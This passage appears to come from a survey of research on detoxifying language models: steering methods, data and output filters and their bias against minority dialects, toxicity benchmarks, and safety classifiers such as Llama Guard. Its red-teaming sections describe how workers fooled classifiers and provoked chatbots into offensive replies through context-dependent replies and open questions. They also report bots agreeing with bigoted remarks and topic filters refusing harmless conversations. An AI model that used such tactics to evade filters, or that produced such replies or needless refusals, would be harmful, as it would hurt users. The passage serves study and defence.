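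The 17 per cent is not comparable with the other results, however. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers gave PPLM 10 tries per prompt instead of 25 because it was slow. They also used a larger version of GPT-2 and a narrower choice of tokens at each step. If all prompts were alike, a 17 per cent chance of toxic text in 10 tries would be equivalent to 37 per cent in 25, and unmodified GPT-2 would have scored about 23 per cent in 10. PPLM may therefore have done worse than the further training on clean text, and generating text with PPLM also took far more computation.

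Later tests of PPLM gave conflicting results. In *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the toxicity probability of a larger GPT-2 over 25 tries was 51.8 per cent with PPLM and 52.0 per cent without it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), PPLM cut the toxicity probability of a DeepMind model from 44 to 25 per cent. Each team trained its own classifier for PPLM, which may explain the difference.

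### Steering with a second language model

Two methods from 2020 and 2021 avoid PPLM's slow calculations by using small language models to judge each candidate word. For GeDi, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a small model on labelled text so that it could predict the next word in two ways, as if the text were toxic and as if it were not. If the toxic prediction gives a word a much higher probability than the non-toxic one, the word is a sign of toxicity. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a probability that the text would still be non-toxic with that word added. The system then weights the main model's choice:

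P(word) ∝ P_main(word) × P(non-toxic | text so far, word)^ω

The exponent ω sets the strength of the steering. An ordinary classifier would have to process the text tens of thousands of times per step, once for every word in the vocabulary, while GeDi needs two passes through the small model. With a large version of GPT-2, generating a token took 0.095 seconds with GeDi, 0.060 seconds without it and 3.1 seconds with PPLM.

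DExperts uses two separate small models. Liu and colleagues trained an "expert" on 1.4 million comments that no rater had called toxic, and an "anti-expert" on 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had. They combined these with the main model as follows:

P(word) ∝ P_main(word) × (P_expert(word) / P_anti-expert(word))^α

If both small models give a word the same probability, its final probability doesn't change, but if the anti-expert gives it a higher one, its final probability falls. The researchers illustrate this with the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The anti-expert gives "her" a higher probability than "his" as the next word, so the formula makes "her" less likely. A list of banned words would miss this because "her" is harmless in almost every other context.

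The table gives toxicity probabilities from the comparison by Gehman and colleagues and from the retest by Liu and colleagues on the larger GPT-2.

| Remedy | First comparison, harmless prompts | First comparison, toxic prompts | Retest, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 88% | 52% |
| Further training on clean text | 23% | 59% | 36% |
| Control tokens | 44% | 84% | not tested |
| Banned words | 43% | 81% | not tested |
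| Raised probability of non-toxic tokens | 39% | 80% | not tested |
| PPLM | 17% (10 tries) | 49% (10 tries) | 52% |
| GeDi | not tested | not tested | 22% |
| DExperts | not tested | not tested | 12–13% |

DExperts also kept the text more fluent than GeDi did, as measured by how well a larger model could predict it. With only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, it reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi. It also worked on a version of GPT-3 that the researchers could reach only through OpenAI's service, because the formula needs only the main model's word probabilities.

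Human raters found a smaller difference than Perspective's scores showed. When they compared pairs of continuations, they picked the DExperts one as less toxic than plain GPT-2's only 10 per cent more often than the reverse. Most individual GPT-2 continuations are harmless, so the two in most pairs probably differed little in toxicity.

Neither method became a universal fix. *UniDetox* (2025) found that the effect of DExperts varied considerably between newer models. In the replication by Surana and colleagues, DExperts also increased GPT-2's generation time from 0.2 to 2 seconds per continuation.

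### Lower scores at the expense of some speakers

By 2021, researchers could bring the scores close to zero. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a web corpus after removing every document above a certain Perspective score. The strictest limit, 0.05, left 22 per cent of the documents and reduced the toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 44 to 17 per cent. They also filtered the output by having the model write up to four continuations and returning the first that a classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none met that limit. This reduced the toxicity probability to 5 per cent without retraining the language model. Using both filters reduced it to 1 per cent.

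These researchers filtered the output with one classifier and graded it with another, so that the filter wasn't judged by its own scores. They also had people rate the text, and the ratings improved along with Perspective's scores, so the gain was real. But Perspective's high scores became less reliable as the models were filtered more heavily. When a heavily filtered model's continuation scored above 0.75, raters usually found it harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30 per cent contained the word "gay". Trying to remove these remaining flags would mostly teach the model not to mention gay people.

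The data filter also made the model worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, it did about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50 to 35 per cent. Predictions worsened most for text that Perspective rates as toxic, but they also worsened unevenly across harmless subjects. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well. Afterwards it was worse at predicting the sentences about women. Its predictions also worsened more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in the English associated with white speakers.

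Filtering the output seemed to avoid this, since it increased the model's loss only slightly, and by a similar amount for every group. But Welbl and colleagues proved that the increase would be small even for a biased filter. If a filter accepts at least a share ε of the texts a model writes, it can increase the average loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/*n*, where *n* is the length of the text in tokens. For a filter that accepts a quarter of all 100-token texts, the limit is 0.014, which is negligible next to the model's usual loss of about 2.4. Even a filter that rejected every text mentioning an actress could still stay within that limit.

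*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reported similar harm from four remedies applied to GPT-2: further training on clean text, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. PPLM doubled GPT-2's perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mention a minority identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, this ratio grew to almost 400.

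That last figure exaggerates the practical effect, because perplexity rises sharply whenever a method gives a near-zero probability to the word a person wrote. Human judgments are a better guide. Workers compared the treated models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with those of plain GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but they also made the text less relevant, less fluent and less suited to the style of the prompt, and these losses were consistently larger for African American English. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation for relevance only half as often when the tweet was in that dialect.

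Xu and colleagues trace the harm to the labels. Each remedy relies on comments that people have marked as toxic or harmless, and those labels carry the biases against dialect and identity terms found in Perspective, so a stronger remedy also enforces those biases more strongly. Besides avoiding a few words in its own replies, a chatbot that predicts a dialect badly has trouble following users who write in it, and they may have to switch to standard English to get a sensible answer. Xu and colleagues also cite a report that Microsoft's Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

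Perspective may also mislead researchers about the size of this problem. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets, its toxicity probability as measured by Perspective was 22 per cent after African American English and 14 per cent after white-aligned English. Human raters saw no clear difference, although they judged only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect.

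### Adding toxic text on purpose

All this work assumes that toxic training data is bad for a model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned this assumption because developers now rarely use a language model straight after pre-training. They reasoned that a model trained on little toxic text may not represent toxicity as a distinct concept, in which case later attempts to suppress it would also disturb other things the model has learned.

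To test this, they trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, from none to a quarter of the total. They then tried several remedies, including a written instruction to be respectful. Another was steering, which finds the direction in the model's activations that separates toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activations away from toxicity as the model writes. The direction is calculated in advance, so steering, unlike PPLM, doesn't require computing gradients for each word. They also tried preference training, which adjusts a model toward answers that people or another model rated better.

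The table gives the models' toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The loss measures how badly each model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

| Remedy after pre-training | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 31.0 | 2.62 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
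| Weak steering | 24.8 | 2.63 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 2.72 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 2.71 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Training on 4chan data made the model much more toxic, as earlier work would predict, but with any of the remedies applied, it ended up less toxic than the model trained without 4chan data. Once 4chan made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, the benefit of adding more for steering began to shrink.

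Under strong steering, the comparison favours the 4chan data less than the score of 7.1 suggests, because that score came with a large loss in the model's ability to predict text. At about the same loss, the clean model with strong steering (13.3) and the 4chan model with medium steering (14.3) had nearly the same toxicity. The results for preference training are more persuasive, because the 4chan data cut toxicity by more than half with almost no extra loss, and because preference training is much closer than steering to what companies do with chatbots.

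Similarly, Welbl and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier built on the activations of their strictly filtered model was somewhat less accurate than one built on the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed some of the model's ability to distinguish toxic text from other text.

It is too early to recommend adding 4chan text to training data. The experiment used models far smaller than those behind current chatbots, and Li and colleagues say that developers should test to find the right proportion. The approach also depends on keeping the steering or preference training that later suppresses toxic output. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove these protections, leaving a model that has learned more toxic language than a filtered one. Strict filtering is therefore easier to justify for a model that other people will modify than for one that only its developer runs.

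### Newer models and other languages

Leading companies now seldom report how often their models produce toxic text. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, surveyed the technical reports of several model families and found no toxicity evaluation in those for OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3. The o1 and Claude reports do cover safety, but that usually means testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, not how often it is offensive when nobody asked it to be.

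The published scores are mostly for smaller models that researchers can download. Kini and colleagues tested models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on about 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, to see what happens when developers turn an ordinary chat model into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The ordinary models averaged a toxicity score of 17.7 out of 100. Models fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning scored 41.9, and those trained by rewarding good solutions scored 31.4. Models that learned by imitating a stronger reasoning model scored 20.3, close to the ordinary models.

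A system prompt that prohibited toxic text reduced the ordinary models' score to 13.5 but left the first group of reasoning models at 40.9. So a developer can undo earlier work on toxicity with training that seems unrelated to it. Kini and colleagues suggest tracking how far a model's word probabilities move during such training, as a warning sign. Their toxicity measurements only partly support this, because the imitating model's probabilities had moved slightly further than those of the model trained by rewards, yet imitating models wrote less toxic text.

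RealToxicityPrompts is in English, and two projects have extended the idea to other languages. RTP-LX has about 1,000 prompts, which translators adapted from the English set or wrote to provoke insults specific to a culture. It covers 28 languages, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), and native speakers labelled it for harms, including subtle ones such as microaggressions. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) collected 425,000 openings from web pages in 17 languages. Models tended to be more toxic in languages with less training text available. Models given instruction and preference training were less toxic than versions without it. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, notes that the choice of preference-training method made little difference.

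Some recent failure rates on these tests are low. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model failed on 2.3 per cent of the English prompts in RTP-LX and 3.9 per cent of the German ones. On *PolygloToxicityPrompts* it failed on 4.8 per cent in English and 8.4 per cent in Italian. The researchers then trained it to refuse harmful requests. Training in English alone worked best on RTP-LX, with average failure rates of 1.6 per cent in widely used languages and 1.0 per cent in those with little training data. This suggests that developers may not need separate training examples for every language.

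Differences in toxicity scores between languages are hard to interpret. *Aya Model* (2024) translated harmless English prompts into 14 languages, and the Perspective classifier consistently flagged more of them in some languages than in others. Either the translations had become ruder or the classifier was stricter in those languages, and both would make a model look worse there for reasons unrelated to the model. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) tested only languages that Perspective supports, and such tests will lose their classifier when Perspective closes. *TriEval* (2026) has already replaced Perspective with a language model as judge.

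### Scores close to zero

A model with a toxicity score near zero can still fail often enough to matter in public. Welbl and colleagues reached 1 per cent with both filters, but that is a rate per 25 tries. By the same arithmetic as before, it corresponds to at least 0.04 per cent per try, or about 40 toxic messages in a run as long as Tay's. Showing that a rate is even lower takes a lot of testing. If a model produces no toxic text in *n* independent tries, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Many researchers now use only a hard subset of RealToxicityPrompts. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), for example, uses about 1,199 prompts. A perfect result with one try on each would rule out failure rates above 0.25 per cent on prompts of that kind. To rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000, a developer would need 300,000 clean replies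 and a classifier that missed no toxic text.

The result also depends on the kind of toxicity that the prompts provoke. ToxiGen is a set of 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Many of the statements demean people in polite language, without slurs. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gave toxic replies to 34 to 40 per cent of prompts from this set. Similar models fail on only a few per cent of RTP-LX prompts, although the two papers graded replies differently.

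Surana and colleagues found a smaller gap when they tested GPT-2 with DExperts. The model produced no toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, but 1.5 per cent of its continuations on ToxiGen were toxic. They graded both with Perspective, which is poor at recognising politely worded hate, so the true figure on ToxiGen is probably higher. The anti-expert was trained on openly abusive comments, so it could do little to steer the model away from subtler toxicity.

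Finally, these tests measure how a model continues a piece of text, usually for no more than a sentence. They don't include users who grow more hostile over ten messages or change tactics after a polite refusal. They also score the continuation alone, so they miss replies that look harmless by themselves but agree with a bigoted user. To find out how often chatbots fail in these ways, researchers had to collect conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave.

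## Collecting hostile conversations and building a safety filter from them

Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, paid people to attack a toxicity classifier and later to attack chatbots. Both times, they used the attacks to train a better classifier.

### Fooling a classifier and retraining it

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues borrowed a method from computer security, where some programmers write software and others look for flaws in it. They trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments like those used to build Perspective, and it reached an F1 score of 83 per cent. They then asked online workers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. A message counted as offensive if it would not be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just ...".

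Workers could win up to five points, with two attempts at each, and saw how the classifier labeled every attempt. After collecting 1,000 messages that fooled the classifier, the researchers trained a new classifier on these and the older data, then started another round. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one.

Workers won an average of 4.56 points out of five in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. By the third round, only 18 per cent of their messages got through, down from 74 per cent.

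For comparison, the researchers collected 3,000 messages from workers who were asked to write something offensive but did not have to fool a classifier. About 18 per cent of these contained a word from a list of obscenities, but only 1 to 3 per cent of the messages that had fooled a classifier did. Those messages relied more on negation, on figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and on knowledge of the world, such as the fact that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

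A classifier trained on the ordinary offensive messages had an F1 score of 42 per cent on test messages from the three rounds. One trained on messages that had fooled earlier classifiers scored 68 per cent. The original classifier scored zero because the researchers had kept only the messages it missed.

The retrained classifier also raised more false alarms on the Wikipedia comments. It caught 86 per cent of the toxic comments, up from 82 per cent, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85 to 71 per cent. The tests with workers' messages probably understate this problem, because their harmless examples came from friendly chats between strangers. Such chats contain few of the harmless remarks about race or religion that classifiers tend to flag by mistake.

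In a final round, workers had to continue a conversation instead of writing a message from scratch. Their average score against the best classifier so far rose again, from 1.6 to 2.89. They could now write replies that were offensive only in context. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but harmful as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

Dinan and colleagues trained further classifiers on 3,000 of these replies. The best one scored 66 per cent when given the conversation and 59 per cent when given only the reply. This gain required a model that could distinguish the reply from the earlier messages. A much simpler model, which averages the meanings of all the words in its input, did worse with the conversation than without it. Context had not seemed to help classifiers of online comments, but the workers here deliberately wrote replies that depended on it.

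### Attacking the chatbot itself

People had written all the text in that project. A year later, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), from the same laboratory, applied the idea to chatbots. This is a different Xu from the one whose team measured how detoxification affects minority dialects. The researchers mainly studied BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Its developers had pre-trained it on Reddit discussions and fine-tuned it on conversations in which paid workers showed personality, empathy and knowledge.

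Xu and colleagues told workers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to trick it into saying something offensive. The worker went first, and each side took seven turns. After each of the bot's replies, the worker estimated how many people would find it offensive: almost nobody, less than 10 per cent, less than half, or at least half.

Three other workers, who had each scored at least 70 per cent on a qualifying test, then marked each message as hate speech, a personal attack, profanity, some other offence or none of these. According to the 2021 conference version of the paper, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, a bot's reply counted as offensive if the worker who had provoked it thought at least half of people would object, or if at least half of everyone who rated it marked it as offensive. That worker's opinion got extra weight because someone taking part in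 a conversation usually follows it more closely than someone reading it afterwards. Agreement on whether a message was offensive was 0.53, slightly higher than the 0.45 that Wulczyn and colleagues had measured for Wikipedia comments.

The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), has 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40 per cent of the messages are offensive, and bots wrote roughly a third of those. Workers got at least one offensive reply in 79 per cent of the conversations, even though some of the bots already had filters.

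### Why questions worked better than swearing

Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which was of little use because existing classifiers already recognised swearing. The researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive subjects instead. In a statistical model that controlled for the workers' experience and the bot they were attacking, the new instructions doubled the odds that a worker would judge a reply offensive, but raised the odds that the independent raters would do so by only about 20 per cent. Workers' own messages also became less offensive.

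Questions probably worked better because they required the bot to express an opinion and contained nothing for a filter to detect, whereas a swearword would make a bot with a filter change the subject. When a worker asked "Do you have a least favorite country?", BlenderBot replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

Polite users aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because bots replied offensively to about a third of workers' offensive messages but to only 12.9 per cent of the inoffensive ones. The offensive messages include hateful remarks without swearing, and a bot may simply agree with these. The inoffensive ones include the small talk that workers needed to keep the conversation natural. Xu and colleagues did not separate these figures by bot, so we can't tell from them which approach works best against a bot with a good filter.

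The odds of an offensive reply rose by about 15 per cent with each message in a conversation, which the researchers attribute to workers discovering the weaknesses of the bot they were talking to. Workers also improved with practice, and those who did well in their first conversation were more likely to return for another.

### Putting a filter around the chatbot

Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on the BAD conversations, the Wikipedia comments and the messages from 2019. In their two-stage model, the classifier checks the user's latest message and the chatbot's draft reply, each in context. If it flags either, the system sends a safe substitute, which becomes part of the conversation so that the chatbot can respond sensibly to the user's next message.

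On test messages from BAD, the new classifier had an F1 score of 80.8 per cent. A similar classifier trained without BAD, called the ordinary classifier below, scored about 61 per cent. A version trained on BAD that saw only the latest message still scored 78.3 per cent, so most of the improvement came from training on hostile conversations with bots rather than from seeing earlier messages. Adding Reddit comments labelled by an earlier classifier made almost no difference.

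### What to say instead

The simplest substitute was a prepared apology that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say". Alternatively, the system picked one of 1,087 safe topics at random and offered to talk about that. In one test conversation, a user said that old people are gross. Plain BlenderBot agreed, but the version with the BAD classifier suggested talking about the musician Gary Numan.

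To compare the two substitutes, an apology and a change of subject, the researchers trained versions of BlenderBot to give each one. They then showed people pairs of conversations and asked which speaker they would rather have a long conversation with. People chose the apologising version over plain BlenderBot 40 per cent of the time. They chose the version that changed the subject 46 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. The researchers therefore used changes of subject in most of their experiments.

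Other responses may be better still. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred a bot that responded to abuse with an apology and some emotion over one that avoided the subject or retaliated. In another study, avoiding the subject and addressing the user by name worked best at stopping users from repeating the offence. These studies don't show what a bot should do in every case. For example, randomly changing the subject would be a terrible response to someone who mentions suicide, a situation Xu and colleagues excluded from their study.

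They also tried to make the chatbot avoid whole subjects, using a second classifier trained on Reddit forums about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. Its F1 scores were about 88 per cent for politics and religion but only 45 per cent for sex and relationships. The ordinary toxicity classifier flagged fewer than 10 per cent of messages on these subjects, so the two classifiers detected largely different things.

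A chatbot that avoids whole topics interrupts more harmless conversations. When people chatted normally, the system with the BAD classifier changed the subject in 0.3 per cent of its replies. Adding the topic classifier raised this to 4.8 per cent. A user who wants to talk about an election or a religious festival may find such a bot useless.

### Training the safe reply into the model

With a filter, the developer has to run two models, and anyone who downloads the chatbot can remove the filter. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried "baked-in" safety, in which the chatbot itself learns to give the safe reply.

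One training example contains an obscene remark about how ugly a man is, followed by the reply "So are you!" Ordinary training would make the chatbot more likely to give that reply, and a data filter would delete the whole example. In baked-in training, the developer keeps the remark but replaces the reply with an offer to talk about paddleboarding. A classifier checks the last message and the reply in each example to decide which examples to change, but the finished chatbot runs without it.

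Keeping the offensive remarks in the training data is important because users will make similar ones. A model trained without insults has not learned how to answer them, and the researchers had noticed that their models often copied the user's words.

The developer must also choose how often to include the altered examples in training. When they were rare, the fine-tuned BlenderBot changed the subject after 0.2 per cent of Reddit comments. At the setting the researchers chose, it did so after 66 per cent, or 96 per cent according to the 2021 version. Both figures seem too high, because the researchers' data filter had found something offensive in only about 30 per cent of the Reddit training examples. But in friendly conversations, the model almost never changed the subject unnecessarily.

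### How well the safeguards worked

The researchers tested the bots on 180 hostile conversations kept out of the training data. Each bot wrote the next reply, and three people judged it. Xu and colleagues later added a test with 180 comments from the Wikipedia data, which nobody had written to trap a chatbot. The last column of the table shows how often people preferred each version to plain BlenderBot for a long conversation.

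| Safeguard | Acceptable replies, hostile test | Acceptable replies, Wikipedia test | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 67.8% | – |
| Filter with the 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 98.3% | 55% |
| Filter with an ordinary classifier | 87.2% | 98.3% | 45% |
| Filter with the BAD classifier | 94.4% | 97.8% | 47% |
| Topic avoidance alone | 73.3% | not tested | 37% |
| BAD classifier and topic avoidance | 96.6% | not tested | 51% |
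| Baked-in safety, by fine-tuning | 75.6–78.3% | 99.4–100% | 46–49% |
| Baked-in safety, trained from scratch | 68.3% | 100% | 45% |

Topic avoidance was the only filter that made BlenderBot significantly less appealing when used by itself. Combining it with the BAD classifier did not have this effect, and the researchers could not explain why. Otherwise, the filters made the bot much safer with little or no harm to the conversation, so developers could not have justified leaving them out by saying that users would be bored.

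Every filter did almost perfectly on the Wikipedia comments, but their scores differed considerably on the hostile test. A company that tested only on ordinary abuse would have had no reason to prefer the BAD classifier to the 2019 one.

Baked-in safety also did very well on the Wikipedia comments but much less well on the hostile test. Its results are best compared with a filter using the same classifier, since the researchers did not use the BAD classifier to alter the training examples. With one classifier, 87.2 per cent of replies were acceptable when it was used as a filter and 75.6 per cent when it was baked in. With another, the filter led by only 5.6 points, 83.9 per cent to 78.3.

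The 94.4 per cent figure for the BAD classifier means that ten of 180 replies failed. With so few cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 3 to 10 per cent. With topic avoidance, failures fell from ten to six, but the drop may have been due to chance.

Most of the failures were mild, since a reply counted as unacceptable even if the judges thought fewer than 10 per cent of people would object to it. The judges thought most people would object to only 0.6 per cent of the replies with the BAD classifier, or one in 180, compared with 12.2 per cent for plain BlenderBot.

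### Cheaper measures that did less

Some developers hope to avoid running a classifier during conversations by cleaning the training data beforehand. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with smaller chatbots of 400 million parameters. One removed any example in which the classifier flagged the reply or the messages before it, leaving 70 per cent of the data. The other removed everything written by anyone with more than 12 per cent of their posts flagged, leaving 30 per cent.

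Removing authors deleted more text than removing single examples but worked less well. A classifier flagged 15.9 per cent of the unfiltered model's replies to Reddit comments, 11.1 per cent after removing authors and 5.8 per cent after removing single examples. According to the researchers, many people who are usually civil occasionally write something toxic, and the author filter keeps those posts. The difference between the two methods disappeared after fine-tuning on the workers' friendlier conversations.

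Banning words barely helped. When the researchers blocked BlenderBot from using any word on a list of obscenities, the share of its replies to Reddit comments that a classifier flagged fell from 10.0 to 9.1 per cent. A second list reduced it to 7.9 per cent. The bot could still agree with a bigot without using obscene words, as Tay's successor Zo had done.

Another experiment steered BlenderBot away from words such as "he" and "she" to reduce gender bias. This nearly halved the share of flagged replies to Reddit comments, to 5.3 per cent, but the bot did no better on the hostile test, where 55.6 per cent of its replies were acceptable. Fine-tuning on friendly conversations made BlenderBot much less toxic in ordinary chat than a version trained only on Reddit, but the two did about equally badly against hostile users. A bot that behaves well with ordinary users may therefore still behave badly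 with hostile ones.

### One word that made the bot hostile

Another experiment with the smaller chatbots showed how easily an operator can make a bot worse. Xu and colleagues used a classifier to label each reply in their training data with a style, such as "calm", "cheerful" or "hostile", and added the label to the text that the model read before the reply. An operator could then choose a style by adding its label to the conversation.

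With no style chosen, 62.2 per cent of the model's replies on the hostile test were acceptable. With the "hostile" style, only 21.1 per cent were acceptable, and the judges thought most people would object to 41 per cent. The "calm" style did not help on this test, with 60.0 per cent of replies acceptable, although it had reduced the share of flagged replies to Reddit comments from 16 to 4 per cent.

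A single label reduced acceptable replies by 41 percentage points, slightly more than the 39 points that the BAD filter had added to BlenderBot. The researchers did not test the hostile bot with a filter, so it is unclear how much one would have helped. A filter might have caught many of the insults, but the bot would then have kept changing the subject, and its operator might have been tempted to loosen the filter.

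The labels worked because the researchers had trained the model to follow them. A system prompt has a similar role in later chatbots, which developers train to follow written instructions. Instructing a chatbot to be rude can therefore affect its safety, and the operator should repeat the hostile test after adding such an instruction.

### From one reply to a whole conversation

The hostile test measures single replies, while a determined user can keep trying. If the system with the BAD classifier fails on 5.6 per cent of hostile turns, and each turn is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in seven replies is

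1 − (1 − 0.056)^7 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. If the true failure rate is 3 per cent, the result is 19 per cent, and if it is 10 per cent, the result is 52 per cent. Plain BlenderBot would almost certainly fail, with a probability of 98 per cent. If only replies that most people would find offensive count as failures, the chance with the BAD classifier falls to about 4 per cent per conversation. That is still high for a public service, because 100 such attacks would produce about four seriously offensive replies.

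Turns are not independent. Workers became more successful as a conversation went on, which would make failures more likely than the formula suggests. But failures may cluster in a few conversations where a worker has found a weakness, leaving more conversations without any. Xu and colleagues ask whether a failure rate of 5.6 per cent is acceptable for release, but don't answer. The answer depends on how many hostile users a service expects and how far a bad reply can spread.

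### What the hostile test leaves out

The BAD classifier had an advantage in the test because its training conversations came from the same collection as the test conversations, with similar workers, instructions and bots. It would probably do less well on other kinds of attack.

The test was also fixed in advance. Its 180 conversations came from attacks on six bots, none of which used the BAD classifier. Nobody in the study attacked the finished system and adapted to its weaknesses. According to Meta's page for the released data, the judges assessed only the last reply in each conversation, so the test does not show how the protected bot would have handled the earlier turns.

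Paid workers are an imperfect substitute for real trolls. They got better with practice, but mostly had to discover the bot's weaknesses on their own, whereas Tay's attackers shared their working method on 4chan. When attackers share a method, a weakness that a worker found only once in testing can cause thousands of failures online.

All the conversations were in English, and the workers who labelled them lived in the United States. The researchers acknowledge that the labelling may have missed remarks that offend mainly a minority, because it depended on agreement among several people. They did not measure whether the classifier treats dialects or identity groups differently. It may well, because its training data includes the Wikipedia comments that had biased earlier classifiers.

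Xu and colleagues released the conversations, the tests, the BAD classifier and the topic classifier, with commands for running them. Meta later used a filter of this kind in its public chatbot BlenderBot 3.

### Llama Guard and the language model as filter

In *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), Meta researchers replaced the small classifier with a seven-billion-parameter language model. Its input is a written policy, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the rule that the message breaks. Developers can still set a threshold, using the probability the model assigns to the first word of its output as the score.

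Judging the two speakers separately avoids a weakness of the older two-stage model, which changed the subject whenever the user's message was offensive. In an example from the paper, a user asks an acceptable question about how to buy a tiger, and the bot gives an unacceptable answer, suggesting the user steal one from a zoo. A chatbot can also give a decent answer to a hateful question.

Inan and colleagues again started with risky messages from people, taking opening messages from a harmlessness dataset by the AI company Anthropic. They had one of Meta's models write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. In-house experts then labeled about 14,000 prompts and replies. To teach the filter to follow whatever policy it received, the researchers sometimes deleted the rule that a message had broken and relabeled the message "safe".

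The researchers scored Llama Guard with a measure that averages the share of correct flags over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. On chatbot replies in their own test data, it scored 0.953, against 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.699 for Perspective. Llama Guard had an advantage there because the data followed its own policy. On OpenAI's data, it scored 0.847, slightly below the 0.856 of OpenAI's service, but reached 0.872 when the researchers added a few examples to the policy. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots that none of the three tools had been trained on, Llama Guard scored only 0.626, still ahead of OpenAI's service at 0.588 and Perspective at 0.532.

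### How accurate filters were in 2025 and 2026

Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 4 12B, a 2025 version of its safety filter, reports that the filter caught 69 per cent of unsafe English replies and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43 per cent and wrongly flagged 3 per cent. These figures are averages over 13 categories, from violent crime to copyright, so they don't show how well the filter detects hate.

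At the English rates, the filter would catch 690 of the 1,000 toxic messages in the earlier invented example of 100,000 messages. It would also flag about 10,900 harmless ones, so only 6 per cent of its flags would be right. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, since ordinary chat probably contains fewer borderline cases than a safety test.

The policy has also changed. Llama Guard 4 has a category for hate based on characteristics such as race or sex, but none for ordinary rudeness. The filter may classify a personal insult unrelated to these characteristics as safe, even though Perspective would have scored it as toxic. A developer who wants to prevent insults should add a rule against them and test whether the filter applies it.

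Meta tells developers they can check the user's message, the chatbot's reply or both. In its internal tests, checking the user's message prevented more violations but made the system refuse more often. Checking the reply lets the chatbot try to answer an offensive message well.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares current filters on several public test sets. The table gives their average F1 scores for users' prompts and chatbots' replies combined.

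| Filter | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9% |
| WildGuard | 84.8% |
| NemoGuard | 83.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 82.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8% |

The top four filters are so close that a developer should choose between them on other grounds, such as how often they raise false alarms and what they report. LLaDA-Guard, the new filter in the comparison, wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts than WildGuard or Qwen3Guard. The two Llama Guards missed harmful prompts more often but correctly judged 95 and 93 per cent of harmless ones. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), WildGuard judges whether the user has bad intentions, whether the reply is harmful and whether the chatbot refused, which helps a developer notice a chatbot that refuses too much.

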